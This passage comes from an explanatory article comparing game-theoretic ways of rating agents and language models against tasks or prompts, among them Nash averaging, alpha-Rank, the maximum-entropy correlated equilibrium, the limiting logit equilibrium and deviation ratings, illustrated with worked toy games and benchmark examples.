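| Atari, Balduzzi and colleagues | 20 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| Atari, Lanctot and colleagues | 8 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, plus a human and a random player | 10 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| AgentBench | 25 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompts for summarising | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns match because, when a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, both players give weight to the same number of strategies. The number of tasks that receive weight therefore cannot exceed the number of agents, and it is usually much smaller. Adding tasks gives the task chooser more options but does not make the test much broader.

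The chosen tasks can also change when the list of agents changes. With eight agents, Lanctot and colleagues found that the task chooser used the Atari games Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. After they added the human and the random player, it used Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. One of the four agents that had tied for first also lost its place to the human.

In AgentBench, GPT-4 came first on seven of the eight tasks. The task chooser put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and the rest on a household task, so GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo at 0.889.

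The most striking case compares seven prompts for summarising text, rather than seven models. A language model used each prompt to summarise descriptions of invented tourist destinations. The score was the number of questions that could be answered from the summary, minus a small penalty for length. Each of the five tasks contained three descriptions with three questions each. Prompt 6, which asked for simple words, beat every other prompt head to head, meaning that it did better on more tasks than it did worse. Yet the task chooser put weights of 0.56 and 0.44 on two of the tasks, and prompt 6 came last. (The printed ranking omits one of the seven prompts.)

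The voting tallies in the same paper help explain this, because they imply that prompt 6 came first on one task, second on three and last on one. Its last place must have been on one of the two tasks with weight, since a prompt in the top two on both could not have finished last overall. One bad result therefore counted for about half of its score. With only nine questions per task and close scores, that result could have been partly bad luck.

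A faulty task can do even more damage. Suppose we add a third task to the worked example, and a bug in the marking script gives every agent 0. The task chooser puts all its weight on the faulty task, and X, Y and Z tie at 0. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that including every available task does no harm, apart from the extra computation. This is true of copies and of tasks so easy that the task chooser ignores them, but not of a task that no agent can pass.

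### When the worst case is what matters

A hostile task chooser is reasonable if the agents will face hostile users. People who attack a spam filter look for the messages it handles worst, so its average score on ordinary messages is a poor predictor of how well it will work against them. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) solves an Atari game of this kind to find a mix of agents that is robust to an adversary's choice of tasks.

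However, the guarantee applies only to the mix of agents. In the worked example, a company that assigns each job at random, to X with probability 4/11 and to Y otherwise, will average 0.58 whatever the proportion of coding to negotiation jobs. But if it has to choose a single agent, X could score as low as 0.2 and Y as low as 0.4. Z always scores 0.5, so it is the best single agent for the worst case, even though Nash averaging ranks it last. If the company can tell the jobs apart, it does better to send coding to X and negotiation to Y, which guarantees at least 0.8.

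An evaluator who knows which tasks matter also has good reason to reject the equilibrium's weights. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from the user. Later designs keep the game but change the task chooser's goal, for example by rewarding it for tasks that separate strong models from weak ones. Under that goal, the task chooser gets no reward for a task that every agent fails.

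## How is one equilibrium chosen when a game has many?

Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver has to keep left or keep right. Suppose both cars are built for driving on the left, so that each driver gets 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. This game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each keeps left with probability 1/3, which leaves the other driver indifferent. If left and right were agents, their payoff ratings would depend on which equilibrium the evaluator used:

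| Equilibrium | Score of left | Score of right |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | 2 | 0 |
| Both keep right | 0 | 1 |
| Each keeps left with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Nash averaging mostly avoids this problem because it uses two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria all have the same value. In other games, an evaluator often has to decide which equilibrium to use. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. *General Social Agents* (2025) needed a single symmetric equilibrium for each of 1,487 two-player games, but only 467 of them had just one. In one comparison of language models, Liu and colleagues computed 128 mixed equilibria, each with different ratings.

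If an evaluator doesn't specify which equilibrium to use, the result depends on the solver. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) ran two solvers on a three-player game with infinitely many equilibria, and they returned clearly different ones. Solvers can return different equilibria even in zero-sum games. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, generated 180 random zero-sum games with many equilibria each. One common type of solver found the equilibrium with the highest entropy whenever it converged, while another usually returned one with lower entropy.

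Computing even one equilibrium can also be hard. For general-sum games the problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD, which few computer scientists expect to exist. The payoff table also grows quickly. With seven players and 21 strategies each, it has 1.8 billion combinations.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. A risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for a player who is unsure which equilibrium the others will follow. The standards can conflict, and the methods below differ partly in which they tend to favour.

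### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Each player in the game becomes a population of $m$ individuals who all use the same strategy. Now and then one individual tries another strategy, and the rest tend to copy it if it earns more. The newcomer either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. If the new strategy changes the payoff by $\Delta$, it takes over with probability

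$$\rho(\Delta)=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a strategy that gains 1 takes over about 10% of the time, and one that loses 1 takes over about 0.07% of the time.

The method then has four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table.
2. For every combination of pure strategies, list the switches that a single player could make. The probability of each switch is $\rho(\Delta)$ divided by the number of switches on the list. Together these probabilities define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one combination to another.
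3. Compute the chain's stationary distribution, which is the share of time it spends at each combination in the long run.
4. Rank the combinations by these shares.

The stationary distribution is unique for any finite $\alpha$, and in rock-paper-scissors it gives each move 1/3. But the distribution depends on $\alpha$. In the driving game, the chain spends $e^{(m-1)\alpha}$ times as long with both drivers on the left as with both on the right. With $m=50$ individuals, that ratio is 1.6 at $\alpha=0.01$ and 134 at $\alpha=0.1$.

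Omidshafiei and colleagues advise raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. According to *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), the usual practice is to use the largest $\alpha$ at which the chain stays connected within the computer's precision. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) also describes treating $\alpha$ as infinite and perturbing the chain slightly. If every losing switch gets the same tiny probability, left and right each get half of the time in the driving game, because the result then depends only on which switches gain, not on how much they gain. A large finite $\alpha$ puts left far ahead, so two reasonable ways of running α-Rank give different results even in a game with only four combinations.

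Copies also change the scores. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a second rock and $\alpha$ is large. Two strategies can now displace a population playing scissors, so it lasts half as long. Paper's score rises to 0.4, while scissors and each rock get 0.2.

The output can also be awkward to read, because with separate populations α-Rank scores combinations of agents. The documentation for the α-Rank tool in OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, gives an example from three-player Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. The top combination is agents 2, 3 and 3, with a score of 0.22, followed by agents 3, 3 and 3, with 0.14. To score a single agent, an evaluator has to take each seat separately and add up the scores of all the combinations with the agent in that seat.

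Omidshafiei and colleagues present α-Rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of strategy combinations. Yang (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, objected that this number grows exponentially with the number of players, and conjectured that the underlying problem is NP-hard. Both can be true, because α-Rank avoids the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium but still needs the whole payoff table.

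### Payoff ratings under a correlated equilibrium

The entropy rule from Nash averaging also selects exactly one CE or CCE for any number of players, for the same reason as in zero-sum games. The evaluator finds this distribution by convex optimization and calculates the payoff ratings from it.

In the driving game, the CCE with the highest entropy gives probability 0.26 to both drivers keeping left, 0.37 to both keeping right, and 0.185 to each of the two mismatches. Left's payoff rating is 1.17 and right's is 0.67. The drivers collide more than a third of the time because maximizing entropy tends to spread probability out, even over bad outcomes.

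Marris and colleagues recommend a stricter version. They first find the smallest $\epsilon$ for which some joint distribution leaves no player able to gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. If $\epsilon$ is negative, every player would lose by committing to any fixed strategy. They then set $\epsilon$ just above this minimum and choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the limit.

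For the driving game the minimum is −2/3. The device sends both drivers left a third of the time and right otherwise. A driver who always keeps right loses 2 in a third of cases, and one who always keeps left loses 1 in two thirds of cases, so each loses 2/3 on average. The drivers no longer collide, and the payoff ratings approach 2 for left and 1 for right. A mass rating would rank right above left, since the device recommends right twice as often.

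The small margin above the minimum gives every combination some probability, so every strategy has a payoff rating. If one strategy is much worse than another, its probability may be so small that the solver needs very high precision to calculate its rating. Marris and colleagues suggest using a larger $\epsilon$ in such cases. As $\epsilon$ grows, the result moves towards the uniform distribution and the ratings move towards plain averages.

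Maximum entropy does not stop copies from changing the ratings here. If right appears twice in both drivers' lists, the uniform distribution over all nine combinations becomes a CCE, and it is selected because it has the highest possible entropy. Left's rating then falls from 1.17 to 0.67 and ties with right's. The stricter version happens to give the same ratings as before in this game, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates before solving the game and share the probability among them afterwards. This works if the payoffs are exact. However, Marris and colleagues point out that two different agents can have identical results against the current opponents and different results once the evaluator adds a new opponent.

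### The limiting logit equilibrium

A third method keeps the Nash equilibrium and chooses one by following a path to it. Suppose that players make noisy best responses, so better strategies get more probability but none gets zero:

$$\sigma_p(a_p)=\frac{e^{G_p(a_p,\sigma_{-p})/\tau}}{\sum_{a'_p}e^{G_p(a'_p,\sigma_{-p})/\tau}}$$

When this holds for every player, the result is a logit equilibrium, also called a quantal response equilibrium. The temperature $\tau$ is the amount of noise. At an infinite temperature, everyone plays uniformly at random. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that, in almost all games, a single path leads from this point to one Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium, as the temperature falls to zero.

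In the driving game, keeping left earns an average of 1 against an opponent who picks a side at random, and keeping right earns 0.5, so the path moves towards left. Each driver keeps left with probability 0.60 at $\tau=2$, 0.80 at $\tau=1$ and 0.98 at $\tau=0.5$. The path ends with both drivers always keeping left.

Following the path matters because solving the equations only at a low temperature can give a solution that is not on it. At $\tau=0.25$, the driving game has three symmetric solutions, in which the probability of keeping left is about 0.02, about 0.24 and almost 1, and only the last is on the path. For this reason, *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) accepts the endpoint as a prediction only after checking that the path converges to a Nash equilibrium.

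*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) follows the path in small steps. Its algorithm lowers the temperature slightly, adjusts all the mixed strategies until no player can gain much by deviating, and repeats. With exact payoffs and a well-behaved path, this provably reaches the limiting logit equilibrium. However, some paths double back, and staying on them would require raising the temperature for a while.

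In large games the method estimates payoffs from samples, and the guarantee no longer applies. One reason is that the best response to a sample can differ from the best response on average. In one of the paper's examples, an opponent mixes evenly between two moves. The player's first strategy always earns 0, the second earns 1 or −2 depending on the opponent's move, and the third earns −2 or 1. The first is best on average, but it is never the best response to a single observed move. Adding noise to the responses reduces this bias. In experiments the method handled games with up to seven players and 21 strategies each, far larger games than earlier solvers could handle.

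In the limiting logit equilibrium, as in any Nash equilibrium, players cannot use a shared signal to coordinate. In the earlier concert game, the path ends at the mixed equilibrium, which gives both friends a lower expected payoff than the coin toss does.

### Why copies move the starting point

The path starts from the uniform distribution, so its starting point depends on how many times the evaluator lists each strategy. If A and B are each listed once, each starts at 1/2. If the list contains one copy of A and $b$ copies of B, A starts at $1/(1+b)$ and the copies of B together start at $b/(1+b)$.

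This can change which equilibrium the path reaches. Let A be left and B be right, and put three copies of right in both drivers' lists. Each driver now starts by keeping left only a quarter of the time. Against such an opponent left earns 0.5 and right earns 0.75, so the path bends the other way and ends with both drivers keeping right. (With two copies, the path starts at the mixed equilibrium and later forks, so this is one of the rare games without a unique limit.)

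Liu and colleagues correct the starting point with affinity entropy, a measure of spread that takes account of how similar the strategies are. It uses a table $K$, called a similarity kernel, whose entries run from 0 for unrelated strategies to 1 for copies. For a mixed strategy $x$ it is

$$H(x)=\frac{1}{k}\Big[1-\sum_i \big((Ux)_i\big)^{k+1}\Big],\qquad 0<k\le 1$$

where $U$ is $K$ with each column divided by its $(k+1)$-norm. Their experiments use $k=1$, so the norm is the ordinary length of the column. For one A and $b$ copies of B, the formula then simplifies to $1-x_A^2-x_B^2$, where $x_B$ is the total probability of all the copies. The number of copies has dropped out, and the maximum is at 1/2 each.

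The evaluator starts instead from a distribution $t$ that maximizes affinity entropy, and multiplies each strategy's weight in the logit formula by $t(a_p)$. The copies of B then have the same total probability at every temperature as a single B would. With three copies of right, the path again ends with both drivers keeping left. In the game of chicken, where ordinary entropy failed, this method selects the same mixed equilibrium with and without the extra copy.

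Near-copies get only partial protection. Liu and colleagues define the similarity of strategies $i$ and $j$ as

$$K_{ij}=e^{-D_{ij}/(2w)^2}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the average squared difference between their payoffs over all the other players' choices, and $w$ sets how close two strategies must be to count as similar. Suppose B has a near-copy with a similarity of 0.5, and A is unrelated to both. B and its near-copy start with a total probability of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for exact copies and 0.67 for unrelated strategies.

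Liu and colleagues' proof for exact copies assumes that any two strategies that are not copies have a similarity of 0. A small $w$ comes close to meeting this assumption but misses most near-copies. Increasing $w$ detects more of them but also groups strategies that are really different. Duplicating an opponent's strategy can then change the similarities, because $D$ is a plain average over the opponent's list. Liu and colleagues set $w^2=10^{-6}$, so with payoffs between −1 and 1, a constant difference of 0.002 lowers the similarity to 0.37, and a difference of 0.01 lowers it almost to 0.

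Another test used prompts that were copies except for random payoff changes of up to 0.01, and the rankings shifted only gradually. The kernel probably contributed little to this, since at that setting it would treat such prompts as almost unrelated.

### One game, opposite rankings

The methods can disagree even when the game is small and the payoffs are exact. Suppose two people each choose an agent for a joint project. An ambitious agent earns 4 if its partner is also ambitious and 0 otherwise, while a cautious agent always earns 3. The game has two equilibria, one where both agents are ambitious and one where both are cautious. Selecting by payoff dominance gives the first, while selecting by risk dominance gives the second.

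| Method | Ambitious | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 3 |
| α-Rank, large finite α (share of time) | 0 | 1 |
| α-Rank, infinite α with equal perturbations (share of time) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff rating, strictest CCE | 4 | 3 |
| Payoff rating, limiting logit equilibrium | 0 | 3 |

The correlated equilibrium ranks the ambitious agent first because the device never pairs it with a cautious one. That is a reasonable assumption if the two people can agree on their choices beforehand. If they choose separately and know nothing about each other, the limiting logit equilibrium is a better guide, and the cautious agent is the sensible pick. α-Rank fits settings where people gradually copy what has worked for others. An evaluator therefore has to know how people will choose the agents before picking a method, and the payoff table does not contain that information. Deviation ratings,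 which Marris and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoid selecting a single equilibrium but still assume that players can coordinate.

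## How can agents be scored without choosing a single equilibrium?

Deviation ratings, which Marris and colleagues introduced in 2025, score a strategy by its deviation gain under a CCE. This is the average amount a player would gain or lose by ignoring the device and committing to that strategy. Different CCEs can produce the same deviation gains, so an evaluator can settle the gains without settling on an equilibrium. The rating of strategy $a'_p$ is

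$$r_p(a'_p)=\delta_p^{\sigma^*}(a'_p)=\sum_a \sigma^*(a)\,\big(G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big)$$

where $\sigma^*$ is any joint distribution that the following procedure can end with:

1. Among all joint distributions, find one that makes the largest deviation gain of any player and strategy as small as possible.
2. Find the strategies whose gains cannot fall below this level unless another gain rises above it. The level becomes their rating.
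3. Hold those gains fixed, and minimise the largest gain among the remaining strategies.
4. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each round is a linear program:

$$\min_{\sigma,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_p^{\sigma}(a'_p)\le t \;\text{ for every unrated } a'_p,\qquad \delta_p^{\sigma}(a'_p)=r_p(a'_p)\;\text{ for every rated } a'_p$$

The solver also returns a dual variable for each constraint, which measures how much the optimum depends on that constraint. If the variable is nonzero, the constraint is tight in every solution, so the algorithm can freeze it. Each round freezes at least one strategy, so there are never more rounds than strategies.

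The earlier concert game, in which each friend gets 3 at the favourite concert, 2 at the other and 0 if they miss each other, takes two rounds. Let the device send both to Bach with probability $x$ and both to Stravinsky otherwise. (Sending them to different concerts would only make deviating more attractive.)

| | Deviation gain | At $x=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bach lover commits to Bach | $-2(1-x)$ | −1 |
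| Bach lover commits to Stravinsky | $-3x$ | −1.5 |
| Stravinsky lover commits to Bach | $-3(1-x)$ | −1.5 |
| Stravinsky lover commits to Stravinsky | $-2x$ | −1 |

Setting $x=1/2$ makes the largest gain as small as possible and gives each friend's favourite a rating of −1. Since this fixes $x$, the other two strategies must each get −1.5 in the second round.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but rounding errors can build up from one round to the next. Marris and colleagues advise merging equivalent combinations of strategies before solving.

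### Why the ratings are unique and never positive

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each pick a move at random are in a CCE, and so are two players who follow the earlier device that draws one of the six untied pairs. Both distributions give every move a deviation gain of 0, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them.

The ratings are unique because deviation gains are linear in $\sigma$, so an equal mix of two distributions has the average of their gains. Suppose the procedure could end with gains of 0 and −2 for two strategies, or with −2 and 0. Mixing the two distributions equally would give −1 and −1, which has a smaller maximum, so neither original could have been optimal. The same argument rules out any two different lists of final ratings.

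Cooperative game theory uses this idea to divide a group's earnings. The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the complaint of the worst-treated coalition, then that of the next worst-treated, and so on. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) notes that the nucleolus is always a single point when the set of possible divisions is compact and convex. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) computes it with a similar sequence of linear programs.

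Ratings can't exceed 0 because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a CCE, and no deviation from it gains anything. The first round therefore ends at 0 or below, and later rounds only lower the remaining gains.

### Copies, mixtures and offsets

Deviation ratings are **clone invariant** in games with any number of players and any payoffs, and Marris and colleagues present them as the first such ratings. Suppose we add an exact copy of strategy B to the table. For any distribution over the larger table, we can move the copy's probability onto B without changing anyone's deviation gains. The achievable gains are therefore the same as before, except that B's gain appears twice, and repeating a number doesn't change the maximum. Listing "right" three times in the driving game changed which side of the road the limiting logit equilibrium selected, but it doesn't change the deviation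 ratings.

The ratings also preserve dominance. If one strategy's payoff is at least as high as another's whatever the other players do, its deviation gain is at least as high under every distribution, and so is its rating.

**Offset invariance** means that a bonus that depends only on what the other players do doesn't change the ratings. If a player receives an extra 10 whenever its opponent picks B, the 10 appears in both terms of $G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a)$ and cancels.

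Marris and colleagues also claim **mixture invariance**: adding a strategy that randomises between existing ones should leave the old ratings alone, and the new strategy's rating should be the corresponding average. The second part always holds, because the gain from a mixture is the average of the gains from its parts. The first part can fail. Suppose three agents face an adversarial task chooser, and we then add agent D, which tosses a coin to decide whether to act as A or as B:

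| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Rating without D | Rating with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1.33 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | | −0.67 |

A is the best choice on both tasks, so the first round gives it a rating of 0 and leaves the task chooser free to use any mix. If task 1 has probability $q$, B's gain is $-2q$ and C's is $-2(1-q)$, and the second round makes them equal by setting $q=1/2$. Adding D, whose gain is $-q$, changes the second round's choice to $q=2/3$, where C and D have equal gains and B falls behind both.

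The published proof treats D's constraint as redundant because an average can't exceed the largest of its parts. This is correct in the first round, but in later rounds one of the parts may already be frozen at a higher value, as A is here. Entering a mixture therefore doesn't change the ratings set in the first round, but it can change the order of the strategies below them.

The ratings also depend on the units of each player's payoffs. If we multiply the Bach lover's payoffs by 10, the friends' choices don't change, but the first round now includes only the Stravinsky lover's gains, which are closer to 0. The device then sends them to Bach 60% of the time, and the Stravinsky lover's two strategies tie at −1.2 instead of scoring −1 and −1.5. An evaluator who puts models and prompts in the same game therefore has to decide how a point for a model compares with a point for a prompt.

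### The link to Nash averaging

In a two-player zero-sum game, a deviation rating is usually the Nash average minus the value of the game. In the earlier coding and negotiation example, X and Y each have a Nash average of 0.58 and Z has 0.50, so their deviation ratings are 0, 0 and −0.08.

A CCE of such a game isn't always a Nash equilibrium, although Marris and colleagues state in their proof that the two sets are the same. For example, the device that picks untied pairs in rock-paper-scissors gives a CCE that isn't a Nash equilibrium. However, each player's moves, taken separately, follow a mixed strategy, and these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same value. The ratings depend only on these strategies.

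Nash averaging and deviation ratings can give different scores when a zero-sum game has several equilibria. In the earlier counterexample to Balduzzi and colleagues' invariance theorem, agents A and B draw with each other and both beat C, B by a larger margin. Adding a copy of B lowers C's Nash average. Deviation ratings use the equilibrium in which C scores lowest, where the opponent always plays B, so C gets −2 with or without the copy.

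### When one convention pays more

In the driving game, both players get 2 if they both choose left (L) and 1 if they both choose right (R). The strictest coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) puts probability 1/3 on (L, L) and 2/3 on (R, R). Under it, committing to either side lowers a player's expected payoff by 2/3, so all four strategies, two for each player, have a rating of −2/3.

The tie doesn't depend on the payoffs being close. If matching on L paid 100, the device would recommend L with probability only 1/101, and every strategy would have a rating of −0.99. Under this equilibrium, the strictest in the game, the players would average 1.98 each, although they could get 100 by always choosing L. This result contrasts with the argument by Marris and colleagues that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs.

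Deviation ratings can't favour the better convention because they are offset-invariant. If each player gets a bonus of 10 whenever the other chooses R, matching on R gives each player 11 and matching on L still gives 2. The better convention has changed, but the ratings have to stay the same. The earlier choice between ambitious and cautious agents reduces to the same kind of game. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever its partner is ambitious leaves 1 for a match on ambitious, 3 for a match on cautious, and 0 otherwise. Deviation ratings tie the two agents at −3/4, whereas the other methods ranked them in opposite orders.

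The strictest CCE does exclude a convention if its payoff is low enough. For example, if the players can also match on a third option that pays 0.5, the strictest CCE puts no probability on that option. The third option is then rated −4/3, while L and R stay at −2/3.

The tie between L and R is reasonable for someone joining an existing group, because the right choice depends on the group's convention. The tie is less useful to someone who can choose the convention for everyone. That person should choose L, which the payoff rating ranks first under the same CCE.

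### A biased cycle

Marris and colleagues illustrate the contrast with averages using a version of Shapley's game, which is rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for both players if they choose the same move. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −8 | −2 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 2 | −8 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −4 | 1 | −8 |

When the moves differ, the column player's payoff is the negative of the row player's. The only Nash equilibrium assigns probabilities 87/241, 100/241 and 54/241 to rock, paper and scissors, and the researchers add this mixture to the table as a fourth strategy.

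| | Uniform average | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −2.21 | −2.82 |
| Paper | −2.46 | −2.82 |
| Nash mixture | −2.59 | −2.82 |
| Scissors | −3.46 | −2.82 |

Rock has the best average because it beats scissors by the widest margin, but sensible opponents would play scissors less often. Under the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the device that recommends moves never gives both players the same one, and each player can average 0. A player who instead commits to one move will sometimes match the opponent, and the device balances its recommendations so that all three moves lose the same amount. The Nash mixture also loses that amount because its payoff is an average of theirs.

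Marris and colleagues criticise the uniform average for ranking the Nash mixture third, and suggest that the mixture arguably deserves first place because opponents can't exploit it. But deviation ratings don't rank it first either. The mixture's worst average result is −3.82, against paper, while each pure move can lose 8. A player worried about an opponent learning its habits would want a score that reflects this difference.

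The researchers then filled the table with many random mixtures of the three moves. When most of the mixtures were close to pure paper, the uniform average favoured scissors, which beats paper, but the deviation ratings stayed tied. The deviation ratings separated the strategies only when the population no longer contained a full cycle. With few scissors players left, paper rated above rock.

### Using the ratings to select agents

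Developers often use ratings to decide which agents to keep, so Marris and colleagues also simulated a simple selection process. They started with eight random policies for each player in a game. In each round they played the policies against one another, rated them, and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. One version used deviation ratings and another used uniform averages.

They measured progress by the equilibrium gap, the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating to any policy in the full game. This is a stricter test than the ratings, which cover only the policies in the current table. A smaller gap means the surviving policies are closer to an equilibrium of the full game.

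Both methods reduced the gap in three-player Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum, but only deviation ratings reduced it in Sheriff, a general-sum game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff not to inspect the cargo. The average payoff fell by about the same amount with either method, so getting closer to equilibrium did not make the players better off.

The Sheriff result is encouraging, but it covers only one general-sum game, compares deviation ratings only with the uniform average, and uses random rather than trained policies. The measure also favours deviation ratings to some extent, because both are based on CCEs. The experiment doesn't show whether deviation ratings select better than α-Rank or payoff ratings, which use equilibria or evolutionary models.

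### Do frequent ties make a poor leaderboard?

Deviation ratings often tie several agents for first place, though people usually consult a leaderboard to find the single best one. When Marris and colleagues applied the ratings to LiveBench, a set of tests for language models, four models tied for first. They argue that strong models often excel at different things, and that nobody can rank such specialists without further assumptions about which skills matter. A model that was best at everything would come first.

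Their Atari results support this reply. They rated 20 agents in a game where two players each pick an agent and a third picks an Atari game, and three agents tied for first. A version of R2D2 did especially well on Solaris, Agent57 on Pitfall, and MuZero on Asteroids and Beam Rider. A buyer who cares about only one of these games can look up the scores for it, and an overall ranking would not help them.

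But some ties have less to do with specialisation. In their 2022 analysis of the Premier League, Marris and colleagues argued that Chelsea, Leicester and Crystal Palace should share the top rating with Manchester City because the four clubs formed a weak cycle. Leicester and Crystal Palace finished mid-table that season. Each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so a cycle like this depends on very few matches, which is a good reason to trust the league table more.

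Whether agents tie can also depend on the equilibrium concept. Liu and colleagues rated 17 language models by their deviation gains under both a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and a limiting logit equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium. The top three models tied under the CCE, which can coordinate the choice of models with the choice of prompts, but not under the Nash equilibrium.

Two agents can tie even when one has much greater general ability. Suppose agent V scores 1 on coding and 0.9 on negotiation, while W scores 0 and 1. An adversarial task chooser picks negotiation ten times out of eleven, so both agents average 0.91. Both get a deviation rating of 0, although V is almost perfect on both tasks and W fails coding completely. An evaluator could break the tie by equilibrium probability, since V's is ten times W's. But adding a copy of V would split V's probability between the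 two, and in a game with several equilibria the evaluator would still have to choose one.

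## What changes when language models are rated against prompts and tasks this way?

To compare language models, evaluators have replaced the hostile task chooser with one that looks for differences between models. The game has three players. Two of them each pick a model, and the third picks a prompt or a task. If model $m$ scores $S(m,t)$ on task $t$, the payoffs in the version by Marris and colleagues are

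$$G_A=S(m_A,t)-S(m_B,t),\qquad G_B=-G_A,\qquad G_T=|G_A|$$

Each model player tries to outscore the other, and the task chooser tries to make the gap as wide as possible, whoever is ahead. The chooser's payoff equals the winner's, so its interests match the leading model player's and oppose the other's. This makes the game general-sum, so Nash averaging no longer applies.

Marris and colleagues find the hostile design unsatisfying because it rates models on the hardest tasks, such as the earlier faulty task on which X, Y and Z all score 0. The gaps between the agents are:

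| | Coding | Negotiation | Faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X and Y** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **X and Z** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Y and Z** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The new chooser earns nothing from the faulty task but earns something from either of the other two tasks whenever the model players pick different agents.

The change also affects real rankings. When Marris and colleagues rated their Atari agents with a hostile chooser, four agents tied for first instead of the three mentioned earlier. The human player ranked 18th by plain average but 7th in the three-player game, partly because they did relatively well on Atari games that were hard for the programs.

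The new chooser also has a weakness, because noise produces differences in scores too. If the bug gave random scores instead of zeros, the gaps on the faulty task could be larger than those on the real tasks, and the chooser would favour that faulty task.

### The king and the rebel

These payoffs allow the two model players to pick the same model. Suppose that both pick Z and the chooser picks the faulty task. Neither model player can gain by switching, since every model scores 0 on that task. The chooser can't gain either, because both players would still have the same score on any other task. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it rates all three models equally because the task is faulty.

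Liu and colleagues prevent this by giving the two model players, called the king and the rebel, different payoffs. The king's payoff, from −1 to 1, is how strongly its model's answer is preferred to the rebel's. The rebel gets the negative of that, unless it picks the same model as the king, in which case it gets the minimum of −1. The published model ratings are the king's.

Applied to X, Y and Z, this rule eliminates the equilibrium on the faulty task, because the rebel would switch to another agent and the chooser would then earn more from a real task. Several equilibria still remain, including these three:

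| King | Rebel | Task | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Rating of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Coding | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Y | Z | Negotiation | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| X (2/3) or Y (1/3) | Z | Coding (6/11) or negotiation (5/11) | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

The rebel plays Z in all three because the king may already hold the better agents. The ratings differ widely from row to row, so an evaluator still needs a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues use the limiting logit equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium, and they adjust both for copies using affinity entropy.

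### What happens when developers chase the rating

The earlier warning that models selected for their Elo ratings drift towards over-represented skills comes from a simulation by Liu and colleagues. Each simulated prompt tests a mix of skills, and each model has an ability level in every skill. A model's score on a prompt is the average of its abilities, weighted by the prompt's mix. In every round, a developer keeps adding random improvements to candidate models until one gets the highest rating and joins the pool.

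Over 32 runs, the researchers tracked how evenly the models' total ability was spread across skills. The spread became steadily less even when developers maximised Elo, but not when they maximised equilibrium ratings.

Suppose models are rated by their average score on a set of prompts that gives skill 1 a weight of 40% and two other skills 30% each. One more unit of skill 1 raises a model's score by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for either of the other skills. These gains stay the same however good the models already are at skill 1, so developers keep improving it. In the three-player game, prompts about skill 1 stop separating the leading models once those models are equally good at it. The prompt chooser then moves to a skill on which they differ, and improvements there become more valuable.

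Adding new prompts made the narrowing under Elo worse. In this version, each round also added the best of 64 random prompts. For the Elo runs, this was the prompt with the largest average gap between pairs of models, a criterion similar to the one used to build the real test set arena-hard. The models already differed most in the skill they had specialised in, so the new prompts tested that skill again. Choosing prompts by their equilibrium ratings instead kept the prompts varied.

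The simulation illustrates the mechanism well, but its assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. In it, a unit of improvement takes the same effort at any level of ability. Real developers usually find further gains harder to make, which would push them towards neglected skills even under Elo. Users also don't always need an even spread of skills. If 40% of their actual work depends on skill 1, a developer has good reason to put it first.

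### The arena-hard experiment

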